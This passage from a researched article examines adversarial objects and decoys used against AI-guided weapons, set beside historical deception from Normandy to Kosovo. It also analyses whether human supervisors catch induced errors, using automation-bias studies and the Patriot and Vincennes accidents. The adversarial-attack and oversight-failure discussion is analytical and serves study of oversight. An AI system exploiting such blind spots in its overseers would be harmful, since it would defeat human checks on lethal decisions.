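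An enemy makes the sampling problem worse, because an accuracy rate describes how a program did on the test scenes and an enemy can choose to present others. Danks observed in IEEE Spectrum that even overall reliability becomes hard to assess once adversarial attacks are possible.

### More than one sensor

A second sensor should help, because an object then has to look wrong in two different ways at once. How much it helps depends on what the sensor measures and how the software combines the results. Two cameras that look from the same place and feed one program do not provide independent evidence. In the clothing experiments, detectors that used visible light and heat together still missed most of the people wearing the special clothing.

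Large military networks can be harder to deceive because they compare reports from different places and times. American generals worry that an adversary's network could detect their own decoys. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* quotes General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who said in 2024 that the adversary now links many sensors and weapons into one network. General David Allvin, then the Air Force's chief of staff, doubted that an inflatable aircraft would fool anyone for long, because modern algorithms would discount it. The article relates these remarks to preparations for a possible war with China.

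A cheap drone with a camera and no antenna can't check what it sees against anyone else's information after launch. Its users may also care less about mistakes. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that even if the algorithms are wrong 25 percent of the time, the number of such weapons makes up for it. That may be true of the attacker's military results, but the mistakes still endanger people nearby. An army that reasons this way may also keep using a weapon after learning that an enemy can mislead it.

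### Tyres on bombers and paint on trucks

In 2023, during the war in Ukraine, satellite pictures showed Russian bombers with car tyres on top, which looks like a deliberate attempt to mislead image recognition. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggested that the tyres might confuse missiles that identify targets by comparing images, but said nobody knew how well they worked.

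A year later the same outlet reported that the US military had confirmed its explanation. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said during a panel on AI at CSIS that if you put tires on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She called this a "sort of classic unclassified example".

Moore's words support a weaker claim than the headline. She was speaking about computer vision models in general, and didn't name a weapon, describe a test or say that any missile had missed. She and The War Zone may also have had different technologies in mind. The article is about missiles that compare images from their sensors with stored pictures, as cruise missiles already did with terrain in the 1980s. A program trained on examples to recognize aircraft works differently and may fail for other reasons. A well-placed official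 thinks the tyres can confuse image recognition, but there is no public evidence that they have saved an aircraft.

Moore used the tyres to argue that the speed of retraining matters. The trick soon stops working if the people using a model can label new pictures and retrain it quickly. But if retraining takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day.

Chapple reported in *Zebra Trucks* (Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, June 2026) that Russia was painting military vehicles in vivid patterns to confuse AI-guided Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told him that the paint may work better than many people realize, because the vehicles no longer resemble the pictures in the training data. Humphreys also expected any particular paint job to work only briefly. According to Novak (2026), in *Ovako odsad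 izgledaju ruska vojna vozila*, many others doubt that the paint works, because human operators still take part in the key decisions.

Humphreys and the doubters could both be right. A brightly painted truck might go undetected by a classifier and still be obvious to a person watching the video. In that case, the paint would matter most against drones that have no one watching. Russian units' use of the paint is only weak evidence that it works, because paint is cheap and soldiers under attack will try many things.

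### Why there are no confirmed cases

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone deliberately causing an error in a weapon guided by machine vision. There is no documented case of the tyres or the paint making a weapon miss. The examples involving the Marines and the Air Force program were tests, and the drone in Zaporizhzhia seems to have failed or succeeded without outside interference.

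Such errors may happen without becoming public, because both sides would have reasons to keep quiet about them. An army that has found a working deception wants the enemy to keep using the same software. The army whose weapon hit the wrong target doesn't want to reveal the problem, and may not know it has one. A drone that hits the wrong thing usually destroys its own camera and computer, and if its link to the operator had failed, no recording exists elsewhere. To confirm that an error was induced, an investigator would need to know what the camera recorded, how the software interpreted it, and whether someone had arranged the scene to cause the error, and normally no single party has all of this information.

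Secrecy doesn't show that there are hidden cases, because the public record would look much the same if nobody had ever deceived an autonomous weapon. Official interest doesn't settle the question either. The US Air Force asked the panel behind the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) to consider examples of AI corruption under operational conditions, but that request would be sensible whether or not the Air Force had suffered any.

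The lack of a publicly confirmed case is only weak evidence against induced errors if armies would probably keep such cases secret. Suppose you think it equally likely that induced errors occur regularly and that they don't occur at all, and that if they did occur, there was a 20 percent chance of a confirmed case becoming public by now. The probability of seeing no public case is then 80 percent if the errors occur and 100 percent if they don't. By Bayes' rule, your estimate that they occur should fall from 50 percent to about 44 percent. If you think the chance of a public case was 80 percent, your estimate should fall to about 17 percent. The disagreement is therefore about how well armies keep this kind of secret, and the evidence on that is mixed. Ukraine published a good deal about the software in a captured Russian drone, but that exposed an enemy's weapon rather than a failure of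 its own.

Cases in which a deception led a weapon to kill civilians would be more likely than others to become public, because the army that launched the weapon would have a strong reason to disclose the deception and blame the enemy. Outsiders would then have to judge the claim largely from recordings that the same army holds.

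## How does this differ from older decoys and countermeasures?

Armies used false targets to mislead each other long before machine-learning classifiers existed, and some of the older tricks already worked on machines. In 1943, German submarines began firing torpedoes that steered towards the sound of a ship's propellers, and Allied navies drew them away with a louder noise. Physical adversarial attacks therefore have a long history and are not as new as they look.

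### What deception is for

American doctrine defines deception by what it makes the enemy do. *Military Deception* (2012), the joint doctrine of the US armed forces, describes it as misleading enemy decision makers into taking "specific actions (or inactions)" that help one's own mission. The U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) uses the same definition and adds that a plan must do more than make the enemy believe something. A false belief is useful only if it leads the enemy to, for example, hold back a tank reserve or waste ammunition.

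Under this doctrine, the target of a deception is a person with the authority to make the decision. False information reaches that person through the enemy's cameras, radars and spies, which are "normally not the target" themselves. The deceiver can try to confuse the decision-maker with several plausible possibilities, or make them "especially certain and very wrong". The second approach usually builds on what the decision-maker already thinks. The manual calls this Magruder's principle, after a Confederate general who in 1862 encouraged his opponent's mistaken belief that the Confederates outnumbered him.

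Russia's tradition of *maskirovka* is broader than American camouflage, since it treats hiding a tank and faking an invasion as one activity. *A Little Masquerade*, a US Army staff-college study that traces the practice from the Soviet armed forces to today's, translates the word as "a little masquerade". The Kyiv Post quotes a Soviet formula from 1924 that bases deception on "activity, naturalness, diversity and continuity" and includes secrecy and imitation as well as disinformation. American doctrine treats camouflage mainly as a way of protecting one's own forces. In American terms, the clothing that hid people from detectors is closer to camouflage, and the FlyTrap umbrella, which made a drone approach, is closer to deception.

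China also gives deception a central place. Ryan and Singer (2025) report in *The Future of Deception in War* that Chinese doctrine requires commanders to draw up deception plans themselves, whereas Western forces leave this to specialist staff.

### An army that did not exist

Before the Normandy landings in June 1944, the Allies invented an army group in south-east England, supposedly commanded by General George Patton. They gave it dummy landing craft and false radio traffic, and double agents reported on it to Germany. The Allies knew from reconnaissance and intercepted messages that Hitler and his senior advisers already expected an invasion at the Pas de Calais, where the Channel is narrowest. The invented army gave the Germans a reason to keep expecting it. German commanders kept strong forces near Calais for weeks after the real landings.

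The dummies were only part of this, probably a small one. Historians generally give more credit to the double agents, since few German aircraft got close enough to photograph the fake landing craft. The deception was convincing because the reports agreed with each other. The U.S. Army manual includes a more general rule, named after the British scientist R. V. Jones, that deception gets harder as the enemy gains more ways to check the facts, but becomes more believable if the deceiver controls many of them.

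The Allies could also check whether the deception was working, because they were reading coded German messages. But they had no way to test different stories before using them on the German high command, and the double agents would be of little use once the Germans realised who controlled them. Britain saved the agents for the invasion, which the manual gives as an example of holding a deception back until the stakes are high.

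### A noise that torpedoes followed

Germany introduced its acoustic torpedo in an attack on two Atlantic convoys on 20–22 September 1943. According to *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a chapter of a postwar US Navy report, the convoys lost three escorts and six merchant ships, and the torpedo sank at least two of the escorts. The Germans claimed 12 escorts in a war order. The torpedo ran on a set course until it came close enough to a strong source of noise, then turned towards it.

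As a countermeasure, Allied ships towed a noisemaker several times louder than the ship itself at the frequencies the torpedo picked up. British and American engineers had a head start because intelligence had warned of the torpedo by early 1943. Canada improvised, and Legion Magazine reports that its experiments began on 21 September, sea trials followed the next day, and the navy was distributing 400 sets within days.

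The noisemaker made the ship harder to manoeuvre, interfered with its sonar and gave the submarine early warning that a ship was near. German crews reportedly had orders not to fire acoustic torpedoes near a noisemaker unless they were almost directly behind the target. The crews could evidently recognise a noisemaker that their torpedoes would have followed, which makes it an early case of an object that deceived a weapon but not the people who fired it.

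It is hard to tell from the losses how much protection the noisemakers gave, because most torpedoes that missed left no trace, and nobody knew how many the Germans had fired at ships with and without noisemakers. By the end of the war in Europe, the Allies had counted 32 probable hits by acoustic torpedoes on escorts and other antisubmarine ships. Seven of these ships were towing noisemakers, three were moving slowly, and 22 probably had no countermeasure in use. If ships towing noisemakers had faced about a quarter of the torpedoes, these figures would mean that the noisemakers made no difference.

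Better evidence comes from two acoustic torpedoes that the US Navy captured aboard the submarine U-505 in June 1944. Bench measurements showed that they were much less sensitive to sound from behind than the Allies had assumed, which suggested that a torpedo might pass the noisemaker and go on to hit the ship. In the Navy's 20 test runs at sea that October, the noisemakers protected the ship well, though one torpedo fired from nearly straight ahead still hit.

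As the torpedoes approached the noisemaker, they had swung widely from side to side, which kept them from passing over it. Nobody had designed the noisemaker to cause this, and engineers couldn't explain it until they finished studying the torpedo's electronics after the war. So a deception can work against older weapons, as it can against neural networks, before anyone knows quite why.

Germany responded with an improved torpedo that the Allied noisemakers affected less. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, lists it as the Zaunkönig 2. Engineers call this kind of response a *counter-countermeasure*, and it usually leads to another countermeasure. *FXR to Nixie* (2019), a history of American torpedo decoys on a personal blog, describes both torpedoes and decoys as vastly more sophisticated today. But a torpedo that homes on sound still has to steer towards sound, so ships still tow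 decoys that are louder than they are.

### How many tanks did NATO hit in Kosovo?

During NATO's 11-week air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, Serbian forces in Kosovo set out dummy tanks and guns for pilots to bomb. Doubts about the bombing's results began as soon as the campaign ended. In *Liberation Of Kosovo*, Fisk (1999) reported that NATO officers logged 250 tanks leaving the province in the first stage of the Serbian withdrawal, all undamaged.

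NATO sent a team to 429 places where pilots had reported strikes. The table gives NATO's claims from the end of the war, its revised figures from September 1999, and the number of destroyed vehicles the team found. The first two columns come from *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* (Castle, 1999), and the third from a British minister's answer in Hansard (2000), the record of the UK Parliament.

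| | Claimed hits, June 1999 | Revised hits, September 1999 | Wrecks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 110 | 93 | 26 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 210 | 153 | 12 |
| Artillery and mortars | 449 | 389 | not given |

In May 2000 Newsweek alleged that Air Force investigators had suppressed a report showing far less damage, with only 14 tanks destroyed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) denied a cover-up. The document was a working draft of one part of the study, and the same magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* dates it to 3 August 1999, more than a month before NATO published its revised figures. Newsweek replied in a letter to the magazine that the investigators had been able to make a case for only 77 tanks, and that they then reached 93 by reclassifying 16 strikes they had first logged as repeated hits on the same vehicles.

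The two sides disagreed less about the wrecks than the headlines suggest. According to the minister's answer, the 26 wrecks were 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns, so Newsweek's 14 tanks match NATO's own count. They disagreed about the other 67 vehicles, for which there was no wreck. NATO accepted a pilot's report if one other source supported it, such as cockpit video or pictures from before and after the strike. It also counted vehicles that were only damaged as hit, and argued that the Serbs had taken damaged vehicles away to repair them or strip them for parts. So the 26 is best read as a minimum for vehicles destroyed, and the 93 as a rather generous estimate of vehicles hit.

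Decoys account for little of the gap. Of the 181 strikes that pilots reported on tanks and self-propelled guns, the team attributed nine, or 5 percent, to decoys. Another 19 were duplicate reports, and 60 were impossible to confirm. Even if all 60 had also hit decoys, the share would be 38 percent. The published figures don't show that decoys were the main reason for NATO's overestimate, although Time's *Milosevic's Famous Cardboard Tank Trick* tells a more memorable story.

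The decoys could still have been worthwhile. According to Newsweek's letter, NATO used 956 munitions against tanks, or about five for each hit that pilots claimed. At that rate, nine decoys would have drawn nearly 50 munitions. Pilots also mistook these dummies for armour, so having a human choose the target did not prevent the error.

### Wooden launchers and expensive missiles

In August 2022 The Washington Post reported that Ukraine was using wooden replicas of American rocket launchers, which were a priority target for Russia. Russian drones spotted the replicas and sent their positions to ships in the Black Sea, which fired cruise missiles at them. A senior Ukrainian official, speaking anonymously, said the replicas had drawn at least 10 Kalibr missiles in a few weeks. Ukraine had an obvious interest in embarrassing Russia, though the newspaper had seen photographs of the replicas.

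The United States had sent 16 HIMARS launchers, the best-known of these systems, and insisted that all were accounted for, but an American diplomat said Russia claimed to have hit more than that. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War thought hits on decoys might explain the discrepancy. Russian exaggeration would explain it too, and outsiders can't easily tell which it was.

In Michigan Public's *A war with recurring themes* (2022), the retired American general Ben Hodges described Russia as launching "multimillion dollar cruise missiles" at wooden targets. Analysts call the comparison of what each side spends the *cost exchange*. Suppose an army has 16 real launchers and 16 replicas, and the enemy can't tell them apart. On average half the missiles go to replicas, so the enemy needs two missiles for every real launcher it hits. With 48 replicas it needs four. The defender gains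 as long as the extra replicas cost less than the missiles they draw and the launchers they save.

Price alone can understate the value of a decoy. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute told The Washington Post that a Kalibr missile fired at a fake launcher in a field can't be used against a Ukrainian city. Russia's stocks of precision missiles were running low at the time, and American export controls made them harder to replace. The enemy can waste fewer missiles on decoys by looking longer before firing, but real launchers move, so some will escape in the meantime.

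Both sides use this arithmetic. Ryan and Singer write that Russia sends dozens of decoy drones almost every night to overload Ukraine's air defences and confuse the people directing them. Russia has also used decoys meant to deceive sensors rather than people. Gluck (2022), in *Russia Deploys Missile Decoys in Ukraine*, describes devices that Iskander missiles release in flight. They emit radio signals to throw off radars and heat to attract interceptors, because the two kinds of sensor respond to different things.

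### What an adversarial object changes

A wooden decoy launcher works by resembling a real one. The closer the resemblance, the more likely it is to deceive both people and programs, since both use roughly the same shape to identify a launcher. An adversarial object doesn't need this resemblance to deceive a program. The FlyTrap umbrella, for example, still looked like an umbrella to people.

This changes what a person can learn from a second look. Someone checking for wooden launchers can look for signs that a launcher is fake, such as a lack of tracks or no movement for days. An adversarial object isn't an imitation, so the person checks whether the system's label matches the picture. That comparison doesn't help with a good replica, because it also looks like a launcher in the picture.

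Whether a decoy seems real to people doesn't neatly separate old decoys from new ones. The noisemakers sounded enough like a target to the torpedo, but apparently not to the crew. They differ from an adversarial object in how people found the weakness. The Allies didn't know the torpedo's exact design, but they knew that a weapon that homes on sound will probably follow a louder sound, so analysts could draw its likely path on paper. An image classifier has no such simple principle to reason from, so its weaknesses can surprise even the people who built it, and an enemy may discover one first.

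Military doctrine has begun to treat machines as targets of deception. The U.S. Army's 2019 manual still treats a human decision maker as the final target, but its passage on electromagnetic deception also covers misleading information sent to "enemy electromagnetic-dependent weapons". Ryan and Singer quote a 2022 Marine Corps publication that refers to deceiving "the human mind, the machine the human relies on, or both". They expect future deceptions to target algorithms that support human decisions as well as commanders.

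When a weapon selects its own targets, its software makes the decision that the doctrine assumed a commander would make. The deceiver only has to make one program produce the wrong output at one moment, rather than create a story that fits a general's expectations, gets past the analysts and arrives before the general decides. This is a much smaller task than inventing an army group, but it also achieves less, since a deceived drone wastes one attack, while the Normandy deception tied down whole divisions.

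### One weakness in every copy

Someone who wants to deceive a machine can also practise on a copy of it. The Allies could not rehearse a deception on the German high command, but they had two German torpedoes to study, and what they learned applied to others of the same type. A captured drone offers the same opportunity, and drones running the same software are more alike than torpedoes were, because two copies of a program give the same label to the same picture.

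If ten pilots look at a decoy and each independently has a 30 percent chance of mistaking it for a real tank, it deceives three of them on average, and the chance that it deceives all ten is about 6 in a million. If ten drones run the same program on the same image, and the object in it has a 30 percent chance of deceiving that program, the average is still three, but there is a 30 percent chance that all ten are deceived and a 70 percent chance that none is. An army that plans for a small, steady rate of errors could lose a whole attack, or have every weapon in it go to the same wrong object.

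The contrast between machines and people is smaller than this suggests. Real drones approach from different angles and in different light, so an object that deceives one may not deceive the next. And people's mistakes aren't independent, because operators can share a habit much as copies of a program share a weakness. In early 1942 the Germans jammed British radars at the same time every day until the operators took the interference for an atmospheric disturbance. On 12 February three German warships escaped from Brest behind jamming that, according to the U.S. Army manual, would normally have given them away.

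Differences between versions of a weapon give some protection against deception. In autumn 1944 the Allies found parts of a second type of German acoustic torpedo in France, with a different amplifier. Encouraged by the American tests, Britain moved to a simpler noisemaker, but kept an extra safety margin in case the second type behaved differently. FlyTrap umbrellas designed to deceive one tracking program also worked poorly against others. An armed force that buys one cheap drone in huge numbers gives up this protection unless it runs different software on different batches. Nobody has publicly shown a single object deceiving a whole fleet of weapons, so the danger remains an inference from how software works and from small tests.

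Shared software also makes repairs faster. Once engineers have found the weakness and retrained the program, they can send the new version to every drone that can receive it, whereas Germany had to build new torpedoes. This gives the deceiver a reason to follow the manual's advice to save a deception for when it matters. A trick that works on every copy is most valuable on the first day of a major attack, and trying it earlier on a single drone risks revealing it.

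### Is this only a new round of an old contest?

Much of the history supports the view that it is. Engineers build a weapon that reacts to some signal, the enemy supplies a false signal, and the engineers refine the weapon. Acoustic torpedoes went through this cycle within two years, and the argument over tyres on Russian bombers is about the same cycle at a faster pace. Ryan and Singer find that the old maxims still hold. Before its 2024 offensive into Russia's Kursk region, Ukraine applied Magruder's principle by encouraging the belief that it was too weak to attack on a large scale. They also think that the principles of deception need to be reviewed because of new technology.

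Older decoys are a weaker comparison for the harm a deceived weapon can do. A torpedo that followed a noisemaker usually ended up in empty water, but a drone that misreads a street may attack whatever else is there, including bystanders. Retraining the system afterwards comes too late for them, so an army can be ahead in the technical contest on average and still make errors that a person should have stopped.

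## Can a human supervisor catch an error that an enemy has induced?

A human supervisor can catch an error that an enemy has induced, but only under conditions that are often missing in combat. Suppose an enemy alters a scene so that a drone's software labels a civilian truck as a military one, and a supervisor has to approve the strike. To catch the error, the supervisor needs information that the deception hasn't affected, time to look at it, a reason to doubt the label, some knowledge of how the software fails, and the power to stop the attack. If any one of these is missing, the strike may well go ahead.

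### What the supervisor needs

If the object fools the software but not people, the video may be enough for the supervisor to see that the label is wrong. To detect a good replica, the supervisor would need another source, such as a second drone or a soldier near the road. Some displays don't include the video. If the screen shows only a map with a symbol for an enemy vehicle, the supervisor has nothing to compare the software's conclusion with.

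Checking other evidence takes time. If a fast drone covers its last kilometre in about 33 seconds, a supervisor watching ten at once has about three seconds for each, which is enough to read a label but not to ask anyone about the truck.

Nobody can examine every picture closely for hours, so supervisors need some sign of which ones are doubtful. Jamming usually provides one, but a successful deception may not. When Li and colleagues made a drone's tracker switch to the wrong person, the tracker's confidence score stayed about the same. If the software misses a target, no box appears and the supervisor gets no request for a decision.

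A supervisor who assumes that software sees the way people do may think a strange label means the software has detected something the supervisor missed. One who knows that classifiers can rely on texture or background is more likely to suspect a mistake. Supervisors need the same kind of knowledge to interpret confidence scores. The Air Force's experimental program gave high scores that would have misled anyone who didn't know how a change of sensor had affected it.

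Even a supervisor who recognises the deception can't recall a drone that has no antenna. A junior operator may have a working link but hesitate to cancel a strike that a commander wants. If the supervisor is only on the loop, rather than in it, the attack goes ahead unless they intervene.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong, and a reviewer checks every target before anyone fires. With a clear and independent picture of each target, the reviewer catches 90 percent of the wrong ones, so 5 get through.

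Now suppose that an enemy has caused the errors and that the deception also affects what the reviewer's display shows. The reviewer catches only 30 percent of the wrong targets, and 35 get through. That is seven times as many as before, although the software makes the same number of mistakes and the reviewer tries just as hard.

Both results follow from one rule:

*errors passed = machine errors × the chance that the human misses an error, given that the machine has made one*

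The first case gives 50 × 0.10 = 5, and the second gives 50 × 0.70 = 35.

Multiplying the software's error rate by the human reviewer's shows how often both will be wrong only if the reviewer does as well on the pictures that the software gets wrong as on all the others. If the software is wrong in 5 percent of cases and a reviewer working alone is wrong in 10 percent, this calculation gives 0.5 percent, or 5 errors in 1,000. The real rate is higher if the same pictures are hard for both. Fog can have this effect, and an enemy may be able to produce it deliberately.

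The problem would barely show in the reviewer's overall accuracy. If the reviewer approves all 950 correct targets, 99.5 percent of their decisions are right in the first case and 96.5 percent in the second.

Real reviewers also reject some correct targets, which puts pressure on them to object less. Suppose this one rejects 10 percent of the 950 correct targets, or 95. In the first case they also reject 45 wrong ones, so about two-thirds of their rejections are mistaken. In the second case they reject only 15 wrong ones, so 86 percent of their rejections are mistaken. A commander who learned this might well tell the reviewer to stop objecting, even though the reviewer had just approved 35 wrong targets.

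### Can people see what fools the machine?

A human supervisor is better able to catch an error when the object that fools the software doesn't fool people, as with the FlyTrap umbrella. Psychologists have studied whether images designed to fool machines also affect people, and their results seem to conflict.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, people looked at such images and guessed how a machine had labelled them. Their guesses reliably agreed with the machine's labels for several kinds of image, including some that looked like television static. The paper suggests that people might be able to help defend against these attacks. However, a person can guess that a program would label a blur a penguin without seeing a penguin in it.

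*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people and machines agreed only weakly on how to label adversarial images, and that agreement varied a lot between people and between images. The agreement seemed to come from educated guesses, as people used superficial features such as colour and had only a few labels to choose from. When five further experiments controlled for such details, agreement dropped to nearly chance.

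Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, measured a smaller effect. They showed people two slightly altered versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered to make a machine see a cat somewhat more often than chance, even when the changes were hard to notice. The changes slightly influenced a forced choice, which is a much weaker effect than making a person mistake a truck for a tank.

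On balance, these studies support Danks's view that a person looking at a clear picture will seldom share the machine's mistake. They don't show that a supervisor would reject the machine's label, because none of them put people in that position. The educated guesses are a reason for some caution, because a supervisor with a blurred picture and a label already on the screen may also find a superficial feature that seems to confirm the label.

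The advantage also shrinks with distance, since people can't recognise an odd-looking object that fills only a few pixels. Practitioners disagree about whether people or software are better at finding hidden targets, though they may be describing different software. Bondar favours software, provided its makers keep retraining it, but Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged.

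### Do people accept a machine's wrong advice?

A supervisor who could spot an error may still accept the machine's answer. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested both with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers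 chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers in about 20 percent of rounds, compared with 25 percent for people with somewhat more background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI can make people overconfident in it.

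However, the curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it measures how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them. The participants also had good reason to want help, since they got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

#### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had also attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves.

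The cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 percent of all rounds with AI advice, and the civilians in 9.0 percent. Those rounds include ones in which the advice was right, but the rule in the worked example uses the share among only the rounds in which it was wrong. A statistical model restricted to those rounds gives estimates of 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the civilians. Of the 50 wrong targets in the example, about 4 would pass at the cadets' rate and about 9 at the civilians' rate.

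This is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues describe it as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. But the cadets were students, not serving operators, and they were identifying drawings in a survey worth a few bonus points. They also took the survey three years after the civilians, knew more about AI, and got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. The statistical model adjusts for AI knowledge and practice scores, but the experiment can't show that military training caused the remaining difference between the groups.

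The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent, but they count anyone who didn't change their answer as rejecting the advice. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is about what one would expect if it included every easy round with AI advice. In that case, the figures include rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer, and the true rate of aversion would be much lower.

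The same counting method would hide some errors. If a cadet's first answer was wrong and the AI's wrong advice agreed with it, the cadet had no reason to change it, and the round would count as a correct rejection. A deception that affects both the software and the reviewer's display produces this kind of agreement.

Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice. On a targeting screen the label usually appears first, so the supervisor may never form an independent opinion. The experiment tested only *errors of commission*, in which people act on bad advice, and couldn't measure *errors of omission*, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Clothing that hides someone from a detector would cause an error of omission, so the low rates among cadets may not apply.

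#### Trust in a reliable system

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the aid had supposedly undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. It usually makes sense to rely more on a well-tested system, but that trust may be misplaced in a scene that an enemy has arranged.

Reliability can also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. In the worked example, suppose engineers improve the software so that only 20 of its 1,000 targets are wrong, but the reviewer comes to trust it and misses 30 percent of the errors instead of 10 percent. Six wrong targets then get through, one more than before the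 improvement. The size of this effect is invented, and better software will often reduce the number that get through, but an army can't assume that it will.

### The aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down

Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq give evidence of how a crew behaves when it believes a missile is coming, which experiments with students can't show. Both involved the Patriot, an American air defence system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In its automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in late March and early April, killing Kevin Main, David Williams and Nathan White.

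The Patriot errors were accidental, but the crews faced much the same problem as victims of a deception, because their equipment showed them a threat that didn't exist.

#### The Tornado

On 22 March a Patriot battery misidentified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and fired in what it took to be self-defence. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had failed. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that several factors had contributed and there was no single cause.

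According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The crew also lacked normal contact with headquarters because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

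This crew could have stopped the attack but lacked most of the information it needed to see that it should. Neither the transponder nor headquarters could correct the radar's mistake, and the crew's training discouraged doubt. The American investigation found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement.

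The Defense Science Board (2005), an American advisory panel, later found that the system for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone" because air defence systems didn't share information well. The operating procedure was largely automatic, which suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

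With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very low error rate was dangerous. Patriot hit two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But Hawley (2017) points out in *Patriot Wars* that these were two of only eleven engagements, or 18 percent. A crew that knew only how rarely the system misidentified an aircraft would have badly underestimated how often an alarm was false.

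#### A second look that didn't help

Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years and studied the accidents for the US Army. In the early 1990s, he had warned the Army against relying on the automatic mode. In his view, the Army trusted the system naively and failed to prepare crews to supervise it. A general asked his laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

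Patriot officers had also spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). As a result, some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had weakened.

After the Tornado accident, commanders wanted a person to take a second look before the system fired. They kept the Patriots in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone made them ready. A Patriot still shot down the F/A-18 under this arrangement.

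Electromagnetic interference had produced a false missile track on the radar. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a possible engagement. Hawley writes that the officer either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired.

The arrangement gave the officer more time and a way to hold fire, but no new information about the track. The officer also misunderstood what the order would do. An Army board recommended a reprimand because it thought there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls that judgment hindsight bias and says that the crews in both accidents did what they had been trained to do. He had predicted such accidents, so he isn't a neutral observer, but his account fits the official findings on training and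 automation.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, along with better identification and communications. The F/A-18 accident suggests that more oversight and control would achieve little without the other improvements, because an extra approval step can't correct a false picture if the approver sees only that picture.

#### When the crew overrides the machine

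More human control can also make things worse. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. If an enemy deception makes operators distrust their equipment, they may reject correct warnings as well.

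A supervisor's ability to catch an error depends partly on decisions that designers made years earlier, so blaming either the crew or the machine can be too simple. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the *Vincennes* and Patriot accidents partly to how the military acquired the systems and developed their software. Ding also discusses the destroyer USS *John McCain*, which collided with an oil tanker in 2017, killing 10 sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software.

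### Disputed evidence from Gaza and Minab

More recent wars have raised the question of whether people can properly review the many targets that AI helps produce. The two best-known cases are Israel's use of AI in Gaza and the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Neither is known to involve deception of a targeting system, and people still dispute what each shows about oversight.

#### Brief reviews in Gaza

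In April 2024 the magazine +972 published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said the program was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military denied that it relied on the program in this way and said analysts had to verify targets independently.

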